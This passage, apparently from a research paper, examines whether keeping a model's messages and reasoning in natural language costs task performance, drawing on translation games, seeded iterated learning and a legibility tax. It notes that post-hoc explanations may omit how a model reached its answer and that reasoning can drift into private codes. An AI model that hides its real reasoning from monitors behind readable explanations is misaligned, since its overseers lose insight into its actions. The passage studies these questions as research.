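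Requiring a model's reasoning to be readable may take away a useful way of working. Its messages can be kept readable without that restriction, because the model can work things out in one text and explain them in another. Kim and Lee's translator kept nearly all of its solver's accuracy this way. The loss that DeepSeek reported concerns the model's reasoning, and the legibility tax in prover-verifier games arose when a single text served both purposes. Neither result measures the performance lost by writing clearly to a listener.

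The separation doesn't help someone who wants to monitor the reasoning itself, because a clear explanation written afterwards may leave out how the model reached its answer. They need the reasoning to be legible, even if that makes the model less accurate.

### Why a constraint sometimes raises task success

In the translation game, keeping messages close to English improved the German translations, both with the naturalness rewards of Lee and colleagues and with seeded iterated learning, which gained 1.2 points over task-only training. This is consistent with the third theorem, which concerns the best possible policy. A constraint can't raise that maximum, because any policy allowed under the constraint is also allowed without it. But a constraint can raise the score that training reaches if unconstrained training settles on a worse policy or one that doesn't generalize.

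Lu and colleagues' simple game shows the second effect. Its agents trained on only 30 objects, and every method scored perfectly on those. Seeded iterated learning did better than task-only training on about 3,100 new objects. A speaker that keeps one word for each property can describe new combinations of properties, but a private code that fits the 30 training objects may not work for others.

The listener in the translation game had already learned to read real English, which also helped keep the messages close to natural language. A model that reads only its own reasoning can adapt as the wording changes, which reduces the benefit of keeping the original wording.

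The strength of the constraint also made a large difference in this game, where only very tight constraints lowered the German score much. Under self-play with human data, the German score stayed near 27.4 as the weight on that data rose from 0.1 to 1, while the English score rose from 19 to 30. Raising the weight to 5 added only one more point of English and lowered the German score by 2.7 points. Freezing the speaker completely brought the German score down to 22.0.

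People already describe pictures well in ordinary English, so a speaker in the translation game has little need for new ways of writing, but a model solving hard mathematical problems may need them more. Qwen, which could already solve many of its problems, wrote about as legibly after reinforcement learning as after supervised training, while the two models that had to learn the skill wrote less legibly after reinforcement learning. If that pattern holds for larger models and other tasks, keeping to natural language should reduce performance least where the base model can already do most of the task.
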